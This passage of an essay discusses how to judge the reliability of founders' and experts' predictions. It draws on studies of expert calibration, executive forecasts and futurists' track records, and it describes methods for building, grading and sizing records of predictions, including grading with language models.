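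Calibration carried over slightly more than discrimination did. That makes sense if overconfidence is partly a habit that people carry from one subject to another, while telling likely events from unlikely ones depends more on knowing the subject. The differences are small, though, and luck in Tetlock's measurements of each expert's skill probably lowered all four correlations.

In *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock deliberately chose difficult and controversial questions. Each had to pass Tetlock's "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test, so the experts never got credit for the many things they would have found obvious. Caplan was defending experts in general, but his objection matters even more for founders, because most everyday predictions are the kind Tetlock left out. A person who is overconfident about hard questions may still judge easy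 ones well.

### Why famous experts were more overconfident

Tetlock also found that the experts journalists and other clients sought out most were more overconfident. The correlation between fame and overconfidence was 0.33, so an expert in the more famous half had about a 61% chance of being in the more overconfident half. In *Ditch the 'Experts'*, Colvin (2006) summed this up for Fortune readers as "More famous = less accurate", which makes the relationship sound much stronger than it was, since fame accounted for only about 11% of the variation in overconfidence.

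In *Clear confident and wrong*, Dan Gardner argues that the media and the public prefer experts who have one big idea and state it with certainty. Confident experts may also seek attention, and attention may make experts more confident. Tetlock thought confidence and attention probably each increased the other.

Tetlock called people with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who draw on many ideas "foxes". In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he says that hedgehogs have made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the last 50 years but are clearly less accurate overall than foxes. This fits Denrell and Fang's finding about economists whose unusual forecasts came true. The foxes' advantage may not hold everywhere. Being a fox correlated with being well calibrated at 0.35 among Tetlock's experts, but thinking style had almost no correlation with accuracy in the Good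 Judgment tournaments.

Tetlock's result on fame weakens the argument that a founder's bold claims are only for show. He scored the probabilities that experts gave to a researcher, not their remarks on television, and the famous experts were still more overconfident than the less famous ones. Some may have been keeping up a public persona even with the researcher. Founders also mostly become famous for their companies, so the selection that produces famous pundits may not work the same way for them.

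### What executives' forecasts show

Several studies have measured how well executives forecast, and executives are more like founders than political experts are. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed US finance chiefs every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. They asked each for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time.

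All the executives in a given quarter were forecasting the same market, so a few surprising years, such as 2008, could have affected thousands of answers. But even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of returns fell inside the ranges. The ranges were also far too narrow by historical standards, averaging 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns covered 42.2 points.

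In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked 331 finance chiefs for an 80% range for the return on their own companies' new investments, as well as one for the market's return. Those who gave narrower ranges for the market tended to give narrower ranges for their own projects too. An executive one standard deviation more overconfident about the market was about 0.42 standard deviations more overconfident about the company. So overconfidence seems to carry over from something executives can't control to something they can.

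But Ben-David and colleagues never learned how the projects turned out. They judged the second set of ranges by their width, and some ranges may have been narrow because the companies really were predictable. Some people may also write narrow ranges on any questionnaire, which would produce the same result without affecting how they run a company.

Feedback improved the executives' calibration, but slowly. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 market forecasts over 12 years. The chiefs' central guesses were right on average, but their ranges were too narrow. According to Benefits Canada, executives whose range had missed the outcome widened the next one by about 7.5 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the necessary correction, and needed another 23.1 points to be well calibrated. Even those with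 the longest track records never completed the correction. A founder gets feedback on deliveries and hires much more often than once a year, which is a reason to expect better calibration on those forecasts.

Goodman, Neamtiu and colleagues (2013), in *Management Forecast Quality and Capital Investment Decisions*, asked something even closer to the question about founders, namely whether a company's public forecasts reveal the quality of judgments that outsiders can't see. They measured how far managers' public earnings forecasts had been from actual earnings over three years, then looked at the companies' next investments. The table shows how outcomes differed for companies whose forecasts were one standard deviation more accurate:

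| Outcome | Cases | Difference with more accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Share price return when the company announced a takeover | 948 | 0.45 percentage points higher |
| Chance of later writing down the value of what it bought | 1,399 | 2 points lower (average 28%) |
| Chance of later selling a business like the one it bought | 5,051 | 1.5 points lower (average 19%) |

These results all point in the same direction, but the effects are small. The standard deviation of share price returns across takeovers was 6.5 percentage points, so a difference of 0.45 points would be impossible to notice in any single case. The first result also depends on which takeovers are counted. Goodman and colleagues counted only a company's first takeover in any five-year period, and when they included all takeovers, the link no longer held. They also couldn't separate a manager's judgment from the quality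 of the company's accounting systems, and better systems would improve both forecasts and investments.

The link depended heavily on whether the two companies were in the same industry. When they were, forecasts that were one standard deviation more accurate were associated with a return about 0.9 points higher. When they weren't, the estimated return was about 0.4 points lower, which may be due to chance. Goodman and colleagues had expected a weaker link across industries, because knowledge of one industry is less useful for valuing a company in another. If the same is true of founders, a poor record on rockets is a much stronger reason to doubt a founder's other forecasts about rockets than their forecasts about social media.

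### Optimism about one's own work

Most of a founder's famous predictions are about the founder's own projects, and people are unusually bad at that kind of prediction. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average but took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. People who predicted how long someone else's task would take tended to overestimate the time.

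Buehler and colleagues found that people predicting when they would finish a task mostly imagined the steps of their plan and ignored how long similar work had taken them before. People also blamed past delays on special circumstances that wouldn't recur. When the researchers had people connect their past experience to the current task, their predictions were no longer too optimistic.

A founder who is far too optimistic about their own company may still judge a competitor's schedule quite well, so missed launch dates are a poor guide to the founder's forecasts about other people. Greenberg and M. counted too few of Musk's predictions about other subjects to test this. But people are also too optimistic about when they will finish a thesis, an ordinary task that takes weeks, so the same optimism probably affects a founder's small deadlines. Missed launch dates therefore give a critic more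 reason to expect the founder to be late with next month's report than to doubt the founder's view of an election.

### Why the same mistake costs less over a week

Forecasts are generally less accurate for events further in the future. Atanasov and colleagues tracked prediction markets from the day each question opened until it closed. In one type of market, the estimated Brier score fell from about 0.14 at the start to 0.09 just before the end, on the scale from 0 to 1.

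A long horizon can also make a small error of judgment look enormous. Suppose that every project has a 10% chance each year of a setback that ruins its schedule, and that a founder ignores setbacks completely and is always certain of success:

| Prediction | Founder's probability | True probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years ahead | 100% | 35% | 0.65 |
| One week ahead | 100% | 99.8% | 0.002 |

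The founder makes the same mistake in both the ten-year and the one-week predictions. It makes the ten-year forecasts very inaccurate, but almost nobody would notice it over a week. So even if the founder's bad habits carry over fully to everyday predictions, they may do less damage there.

Real weekly predictions are often much less certain than this. If a supplier is late a third of the time, a founder who ignores setbacks will make poor weekly predictions too. But a founder who deals with that supplier constantly will find it hard to keep ignoring the delays.

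### How far a missed ten-year claim should count

These findings allow a rough estimate of how much a failed ten-year claim should lower confidence in a founder's predictions about the next week. Suppose the better half of founders on ten-year claims get 50% right and the worse half get 25%. Suppose also that the better half on weekly predictions get 90% right and the worse half get 80%, and that a founder in the worse half on one kind of prediction has a 68% chance of being in the worse half on the other, as with calibration among Tetlock's experts.

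If a founder's ten-year claim fails, the odds that the founder is in the worse half on such claims rise from even to 0.75/0.50, or 1.5 to 1. That is a probability of 60%. The chance of being in the worse half on weekly predictions then becomes:

0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.54

The expected hit rate on weekly predictions falls from 85% to 84.6%. The same method gives the effect of other evidence:

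| What the reader learns | Chance of being in the worse half on weekly predictions | Expected weekly hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 85.0% |
| One ten-year claim failed | 54% | 84.6% |
| Five unrelated ten-year claims failed | 64% | 83.6% |
| The founder is certainly in the worse half on ten-year claims | 68% | 83.2% |
| One weekly prediction failed | 67% | 83.3% |

One failed prediction about next week should lower an estimate of the founder's accuracy on everyday predictions about as much as knowing for certain that the founder is in the worse half of forecasters on ten-year claims. Failed ten-year claims should count for even less if a critic chose them from a much longer list.

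The hit rates in this example are invented, and a wider gap between good and bad weekly forecasters would make every kind of evidence matter more. The 68% is also uncertain, because Tetlock's experts answered questions about politics, and the link between a founder's ten-year predictions and forecasts of the next brake delivery could easily be weaker. But even if the figure were 100%, so that the worse half on ten-year claims were always the worse half on weekly ones, a single failed ten-year claim would lower the expected weekly hit rate by only one percentage point, to 84%.

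Failed bold claims are more useful for judging a founder's confidence. Tetlock's experts who were overconfident about one subject or time horizon tended to be overconfident about others, and finance chiefs who were overconfident about the stock market tended to be overconfident about their own companies. If a founder has often been wrong after claiming to be nearly certain, a listener has some reason to treat the founder's "definitely" as "probably" on other hard questions too, especially questions about the founder's own work.

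## How to build and grade a full record

These estimates use invented hit rates because full records of founders' predictions are so rare. Someone with access to a founder's predictions could build one, and a critic who has only the public record can follow most of the same steps:

1. Fix the period and the sources before reading anything. A critic who chooses them later can stop just after a famous failure.
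2. Take every statement that meets a written definition of a prediction, however dull.
3. Write the resolution criteria before looking up any outcomes.
4. Have several people grade each prediction separately.
5. Record how late each event was, as well as whether it met its date.
6. Compare the results with a reference class, or with other people's forecasts of the same events.

### Turning statements into gradable predictions

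To collect every statement, a grader has to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has founded several companies, predicted in the 1990s that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade these as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, a hit rate of 50%, but the two graded as a single prediction would have been a miss.

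Repeated claims cause a similar problem. Elonalysis' *Methodology* describes a site that automatically scans Musk's posts, company filings, interviews and court documents, and links restatements of a claim to the original. A grader could keep one entry per claim and list every date the founder gave for it. Ten repeats would then not count as ten separate failures, but readers could still see whether the founder learned from earlier missed dates.

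The resolution criteria must specify how strictly to treat dates. In a second study, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong gave volunteers written rules for this. A prediction of a major pandemic in 2018 would count as false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would count as true or weakly true. Volunteers also had to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

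Graders also need the original context. In 1949, the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The sentence comes from a passage about hospitals for old people on the Moon, which suggests that he meant travel for ordinary people. Before finding that context, one reader took the prediction as a clear success because people reached space in 1961.

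Graders disagree even when they have written rules. Armstrong had 34 volunteers grade the 2019 predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. They disagreed most about a claim that computers would be so common that a student not having one would rarely be a problem. Their grades had a standard deviation of 1.7 out of a possible 2, which would require an even split between "true" and "false". One person's grade is therefore weak evidence of whether such a claim came true.

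Kurzweil makes a good case for recording how late a prediction comes true. He bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, $20,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he asks whose vision would have been right if a computer did not pass until 2033. Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil would be off by four years, while Kurzweil thinks Kapor's view implies an error of centuries. A grader who records "four years late" keeps the size of the error without calling the prediction correct.

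Comparing the record with other forecasts is the hardest step when grading founders, but the easiest when grading sports pundits. MissedTakes' *How Accurate Are NFL Experts' Predictions?* grades 11,180 predictions about American football, along with a naive guess on each question, such as that the favourite will win. The average prediction scored 61.9 out of 100, 17.6 points more than the naive guess. The gap between types of question was far larger. Predictions about who would make a team's roster averaged 89.6, while those about who would earn certain honours averaged 0.0 over 65 attempts, so a pundit who predicted only rosters would look far more accurate than one who predicted only honours. The average of exactly zero may also mean that the scoring rule was too strict.

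A founder's critics could ask other people to forecast the same events now, then compare their accuracy with the founder's once the results are known. One of Armstrong's readers suggested doing this with Kurzweil, who would make new predictions. Non-experts would say which ones they agreed with, and everyone would check the results ten years later. Another reader objected that much of the difficulty is in thinking of a prediction. That objection is fair if the test is meant to measure originality, but it matters less for a launch date, where it is obvious what to predict and the only difficulty is getting the date right.

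### How many predictions are enough

Suppose a founder gives each of 110 unrelated predictions an 80% chance. About 88 should come true if the founder is well calibrated, and about 77 if the founder is right only 70% of the time. A critic who calls the founder overconfident when 81 or fewer come true would wrongly accuse a calibrated founder about 6% of the time and correctly identify the overconfident one about 82% of the time.

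Researchers often aim for 5% and 80%. The number of predictions this requires is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

Here p is the stated confidence, q is the real hit rate, and the numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a founder who always says 80%:

| Real hit rate | Independent predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 60% | 29 |
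| 70% | About 110 |
| 75% | About 420 |

A critic can show gross overconfidence with a short list of predictions, as long as nobody chose the predictions based on how they turned out. Detecting moderate overconfidence takes a hundred or more.

These numbers assume that the predictions are independent. If every pair of predictions has the same correlation r, then n of them carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

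Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For events that each have an even chance, a correlation of 0.5 means that any two of them turn out the same way 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. That seems plausible for claims about self-driving, since they nearly all depend on the same software. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between predictions on the same subject and none between subjects:

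| Predictions | Subjects | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 2 |
| 600 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the self-driving goals in the New York Times count have that correlation, they provide about as much information as two unrelated predictions, and collecting hundreds more would add almost nothing. One of Armstrong's readers gave the extreme example of someone making 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. Nearly all the predictions would succeed or fail together.

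A weak correlation across a whole record also matters. If every pair of predictions has a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because they all depend on the economy or on the founder's general optimism, the effective number of independent predictions cannot exceed 20, however many are collected. A grader should therefore look for more subjects before more quotations.

Even a large comparison can also fail to show which of two forecasters is better if they are closely matched. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on the same questions. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. But if the two teams had been equally good, a gap at least that large would have appeared about 93% of the time.

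### How Kurzweil scored both 86% and 7%

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 from his 1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147 and judged 115 (78%) entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", mostly meaning they would come true within a year or two, which brought the total to 86%. He judged only three wrong. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, later repeated the 86% figure.

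Other graders reached very different figures:

| Grader | Predictions | Share counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, including "essentially correct" | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Kurzweil, "entirely correct" only | 147 for 2009 | 78% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Dan Luu, a software engineer | 59 for various years up to 2019 | 7% |

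The volunteers' figures include predictions they rated "weakly true". The three counts also divide Kurzweil's text into predictions differently. He had earlier claimed that 102 of 108 predictions were correct, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* traces those 108 to the same book as the 147.

Kurzweil's allowance for lateness accounts for only 8 of the 79 points between the highest and lowest figures. Much more of the gap comes from how people interpret his words. He predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and graded this as correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He argues that critics shouldn't apply today's marketing categories to a prediction from the 1990s. That is reasonable for smartphones, but few readers at the time would have thought he was talking about cameras.

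He was just as generous about a prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, camera, music player and printer, counted the processors inside each device to reach "close to a dozen", and graded the prediction "essentially correct".

Kurzweil and Luu also disagreed about a prediction that computers would come in sizes ranging from rings, pins and credit cards up to books. Kurzweil called it essentially correct because small devices with screens existed. Luu marked it false because people used only the book-sized ones, and the prediction joined the sizes with "and". Luu's reading is closer to the text, though a grader who split the sentence into four predictions would have counted one hit and three misses.

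The rest of the gap comes partly from which predictions each person graded. Luu used a Wikipedia list, as it stood when Diamandis cited it, that included predictions for 2019, which did worse. In Armstrong's second study, 52% of the grades were simply "false". Luu also left out predictions he thought too vague to grade. Including three that he considered arguable successes would have raised his figure from 7% to 11%.

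Kurzweil accuses his critics of selection bias, and cites one who listed three of his accurate predictions and five supposedly false ones. This complaint doesn't apply to Armstrong, whose volunteers graded predictions from the whole book. For the 2009 predictions, 30% to 42% is probably the fairest estimate of Kurzweil's accuracy, because it covers the full set and he didn't do the grading. But the volunteers came from online communities with their own opinions of him, and the two groups' results differed by 12 points, so the estimate depends heavily on who does the grading.

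The results also depend on how the grades are combined. In the second study, 12% of individual grades were "true". Luu averaged the grades for each of the 105 predictions and found that only 3 (3%) rounded to "true". Both figures are correct, but averaging can keep a prediction from being rated "true" even when most graders chose that grade. If eight people say "true" (1) and two say "false" (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also lowered the false share, from 52% of individual grades to about 30% of predictions.

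### Two readings of past futurists

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people can say anything useful about the distant future. His *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports on predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a consultancy, went through about a third of their non-fiction and graded hundreds of predictions, most for at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky found Asimov's record quite impressive because the predictions were detailed and far from obvious.

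Luu looked at people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower hit rates. Among those who made enough concrete predictions to grade, the best was right 10% of the time and the physicist Michio Kaku only 3%.

Some of the difference comes from the grading rules. Karnofsky left out every prediction that Arb had graded "ambiguous or near miss", while Luu left out ambiguous predictions but counted near misses as wrong. If 35 out of 100 predictions are right, 35 wrong, 15 near misses and 15 ambiguous, Karnofsky's rule gives 35 out of 70, or 50%, and Luu's gives 35 out of 85, or 41%. Luu would also have refused to grade some of the supposed successes, such as a statement that something "may well" happen.

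However, Luu accepts that the three writers would still do much better than his futurists under stricter rules, so most of the gap probably comes from the people and the kinds of prediction they made. Neither group is a random sample. Karnofsky picked the writers because people call them the "Big Three", but one of his readers pointed out that writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous might never have become famous. Luu chose the futurists from an existing list to avoid picking them himself. When they all did badly, he added some better forecasters from memory for contrast, which he warns could have introduced bias.

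Arb offered to pay readers for finding errors in its grades, which is a cheap way to get more graders. One reader challenged the grade for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb had graded the prediction as correct, apparently because autopilots exist. Its data collector agreed to change the grade to "ambiguous", but the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss.

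Karnofsky also separates overconfidence from inaccuracy, two failings that critics often combine. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known 1967 book, were right. One researcher took its authors to be 90% to 95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were often overconfident, but thinks being right 40% to 50% of the time on interesting questions is still useful.

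This defence works only if the successful predictions were interesting. Luu found that Kurzweil's successes tended to be safe predictions, such as wider use of cochlear implants (hearing devices). If someone gets 40 of 50 safe predictions right and none of 50 bold ones, their overall hit rate is 40% even though every bold prediction failed. Arb did grade difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), but decades later. Graders can more easily judge what was obvious at the time if they rate difficulty before learning the outcomes.

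### What published personal records can show

A few people have published scores for their own predictions. Greenberg, for example, logged 149 predictions, and 67% of them came true, four points below his average confidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would fall at least that far short by chance in about one of every seven sets of 149 predictions, so the gap is no evidence of overconfidence.

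An average can hide opposite errors, though. Suppose he had given 75 of the predictions a 92% chance and the other 74 a 50% chance, and 67% of each group came true. The averages would be the same, but he would have been very overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second. Readers need to see the results at each level of confidence.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published his results in this form. For years he posted predictions for the coming year, each with a probability, and later reported how many had come true at each probability level. They covered politics, world events and his own life. Because he posted them in advance and reported his misses as well as his hits, readers didn't have to rely on his memory.

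Even so, one year's list can't show much about any one confidence level. If someone spreads 100 predictions evenly over six levels, each gets about 17. Telling an 80% hit rate from a 70% one at a single level would take six or seven such lists, even if the predictions were independent. Predictions at 50% are no use for checking calibration, because the forecaster could have turned any hit into a miss by wording the prediction the other way round.

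The forecaster also chooses the questions. Someone who gets 30 out of 50 hard predictions right has a hit rate of 60%. By adding 150 predictions that nobody would dispute, they can raise it to 90% without getting any better at forecasting. If they give the easy ones a 99% chance, they will look well calibrated too. Alexander later partly addressed this by inviting readers to forecast the same questions, so people could compare his answers with theirs.

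A record of bets can also mislead because people bet only when they find someone who disagrees. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score and explains that Caplan mostly bet against other people's bad predictions. This takes skill, but winning every bet against people who expect economic collapse doesn't show how accurately Caplan would forecast next year's growth.

A newer project ranks people whether or not they keep records. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, describes a database that uses AI to track tens of thousands of predictions over many decades, and was surprised to find himself its highest-ranked individual. Caplan had a higher hit rate but fewer predictions. The database ranks people by Wilson score, which in effect uses the low end of the range in which their true hit rate probably lies:

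| Record | Hit rate | Low end of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 160 out of 200 | 80% | 74% |

The Wilson score prevents a lucky short record from reaching the top, but it doesn't adjust for difficulty, so someone who makes thousands of safe predictions can still outrank someone who makes hundreds of hard ones. Tabarrok noticed that some statements the AI counted as predictions seemed to be about current events, and advised readers to be skeptical of the numbers.

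### How well language models grade predictions

Grading by hand is slow. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully, even with help from AI. At that rate, grading the 602 goals in the Times count would take about 130 hours.

Bosse and colleagues built a system that resolves questions automatically. Three copies of a language model search the web and answer separately, and a different model breaks ties. When an expert checked a random 100 of the system's 1,499 answers, 4 were wrong. The researchers estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

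That is good enough for most purposes, but these questions were much clearer than what founders say on stage. AI had written them with exact criteria, and filters kept only about one in nine, partly by checking that a machine could resolve them. Even so, the expert found three of the 100 questions impossible to resolve properly, and the system flagged only one of them. This could be a serious problem with a founder's record. NDTV reports that a third of Musk's goals in the Times count were unverifiable, and a model that guesses their outcomes would make the record look more complete than it is.

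Extracting predictions from ordinary prose is harder. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a newspaper article by Asimov to o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. Arb's human readers had found 14 predictions in the article. o1 found 10 of them and gave 7 of those the same grade as Arb had. An older model was inconsistent, finding anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text.

Spicer then tried a longer text, a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about what AI would be like in each year up to 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), he counted 33 predictions by hand. The model, o3-mini, listed 29, of which he judged 23 valid, including two he had overlooked. But it merged some separate predictions and missed others. It also made up a 2030 deadline for one prediction, then graded it as though 2030 had already passed.

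On a scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), its grades differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75. Marking every prediction "partly correct" would have produced about the same average difference. The model couldn't search the web, and its training data ended in October 2023, so it often lacked the facts. Current models can search and are far more capable, so they would probably do much better, but these tests still show which mistakes to look for.

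When most predictions fail, grading errors tend to raise the apparent hit rate, because there are more misses to misgrade than hits. Suppose a founder's true hit rate is 20%. If a model misgrades 5% of the hits and 5% of the misses, the rate will appear to be 23%. If it misgrades 30% of each, the rate will appear to be 38%. People could check a random sample of the model's grades to estimate its error rates and correct for them. Someone should also read part of the source material to look for predictions the model overlooked.

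### What a company's own files would add

A model can search only the material it has, so even perfect software would miss a founder's private predictions. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of how well financial analysts forecast company earnings, lists what researchers would need to compare experts in other fields: an archive of outcomes, an archive of predictions by identifiable people, and several predictions of each outcome. The researchers looked for other suitable archives and found none, but suggested that insiders might have some to share under an agreement.

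A company's files often come close to a full record. Project schedules, budgets, hiring plans and board papers contain dated expectations, and the company usually knows the outcomes, even for small goals that outsiders could never verify. If the founder, the chief engineer and the finance chief each estimated when the same product would ship, a grader could compare their estimates directly.

A grader could also use the files to measure the selection ratio instead of guessing it, by checking what share of the hits and what share of the misses became public. Critics could then use that ratio to correct other public lists from the same period that were compiled in a similar way.

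Old schedules seldom contain probabilities. A company can also choose which old files to release, and people may have overwritten early schedules with later ones, so an outside grader should ask for every saved version from a period chosen in advance.

A better method would be to have the founder write down new predictions, with a probability for each. Three every working day would make about 750 in a year. If these covered 25 projects equally, with a correlation of 0.1 within each project and none between projects, they would carry as much information as about 190 independent predictions. That is enough to tell an 80% hit rate from a 70% one. Grading all 750 would take about 160 hours, at 13 minutes each. The founder might take more care than usual because the predictions would be graded, so the results could be better than the founder's normal judgment.

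A year of such records would contain few outcomes for long-term predictions, but the founder's written reasons might give an early indication of how accurate those predictions will be. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, 2026) describes using language models to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in over 55,000 forecasts with written explanations. The patterns helped predict accuracy, and were better at identifying people likely to do badly than at identifying the very best. Past accuracy was a better predictor of a forecaster's skill, so the patterns would be most useful for ten-year claims, where nobody has enough past results to judge by.
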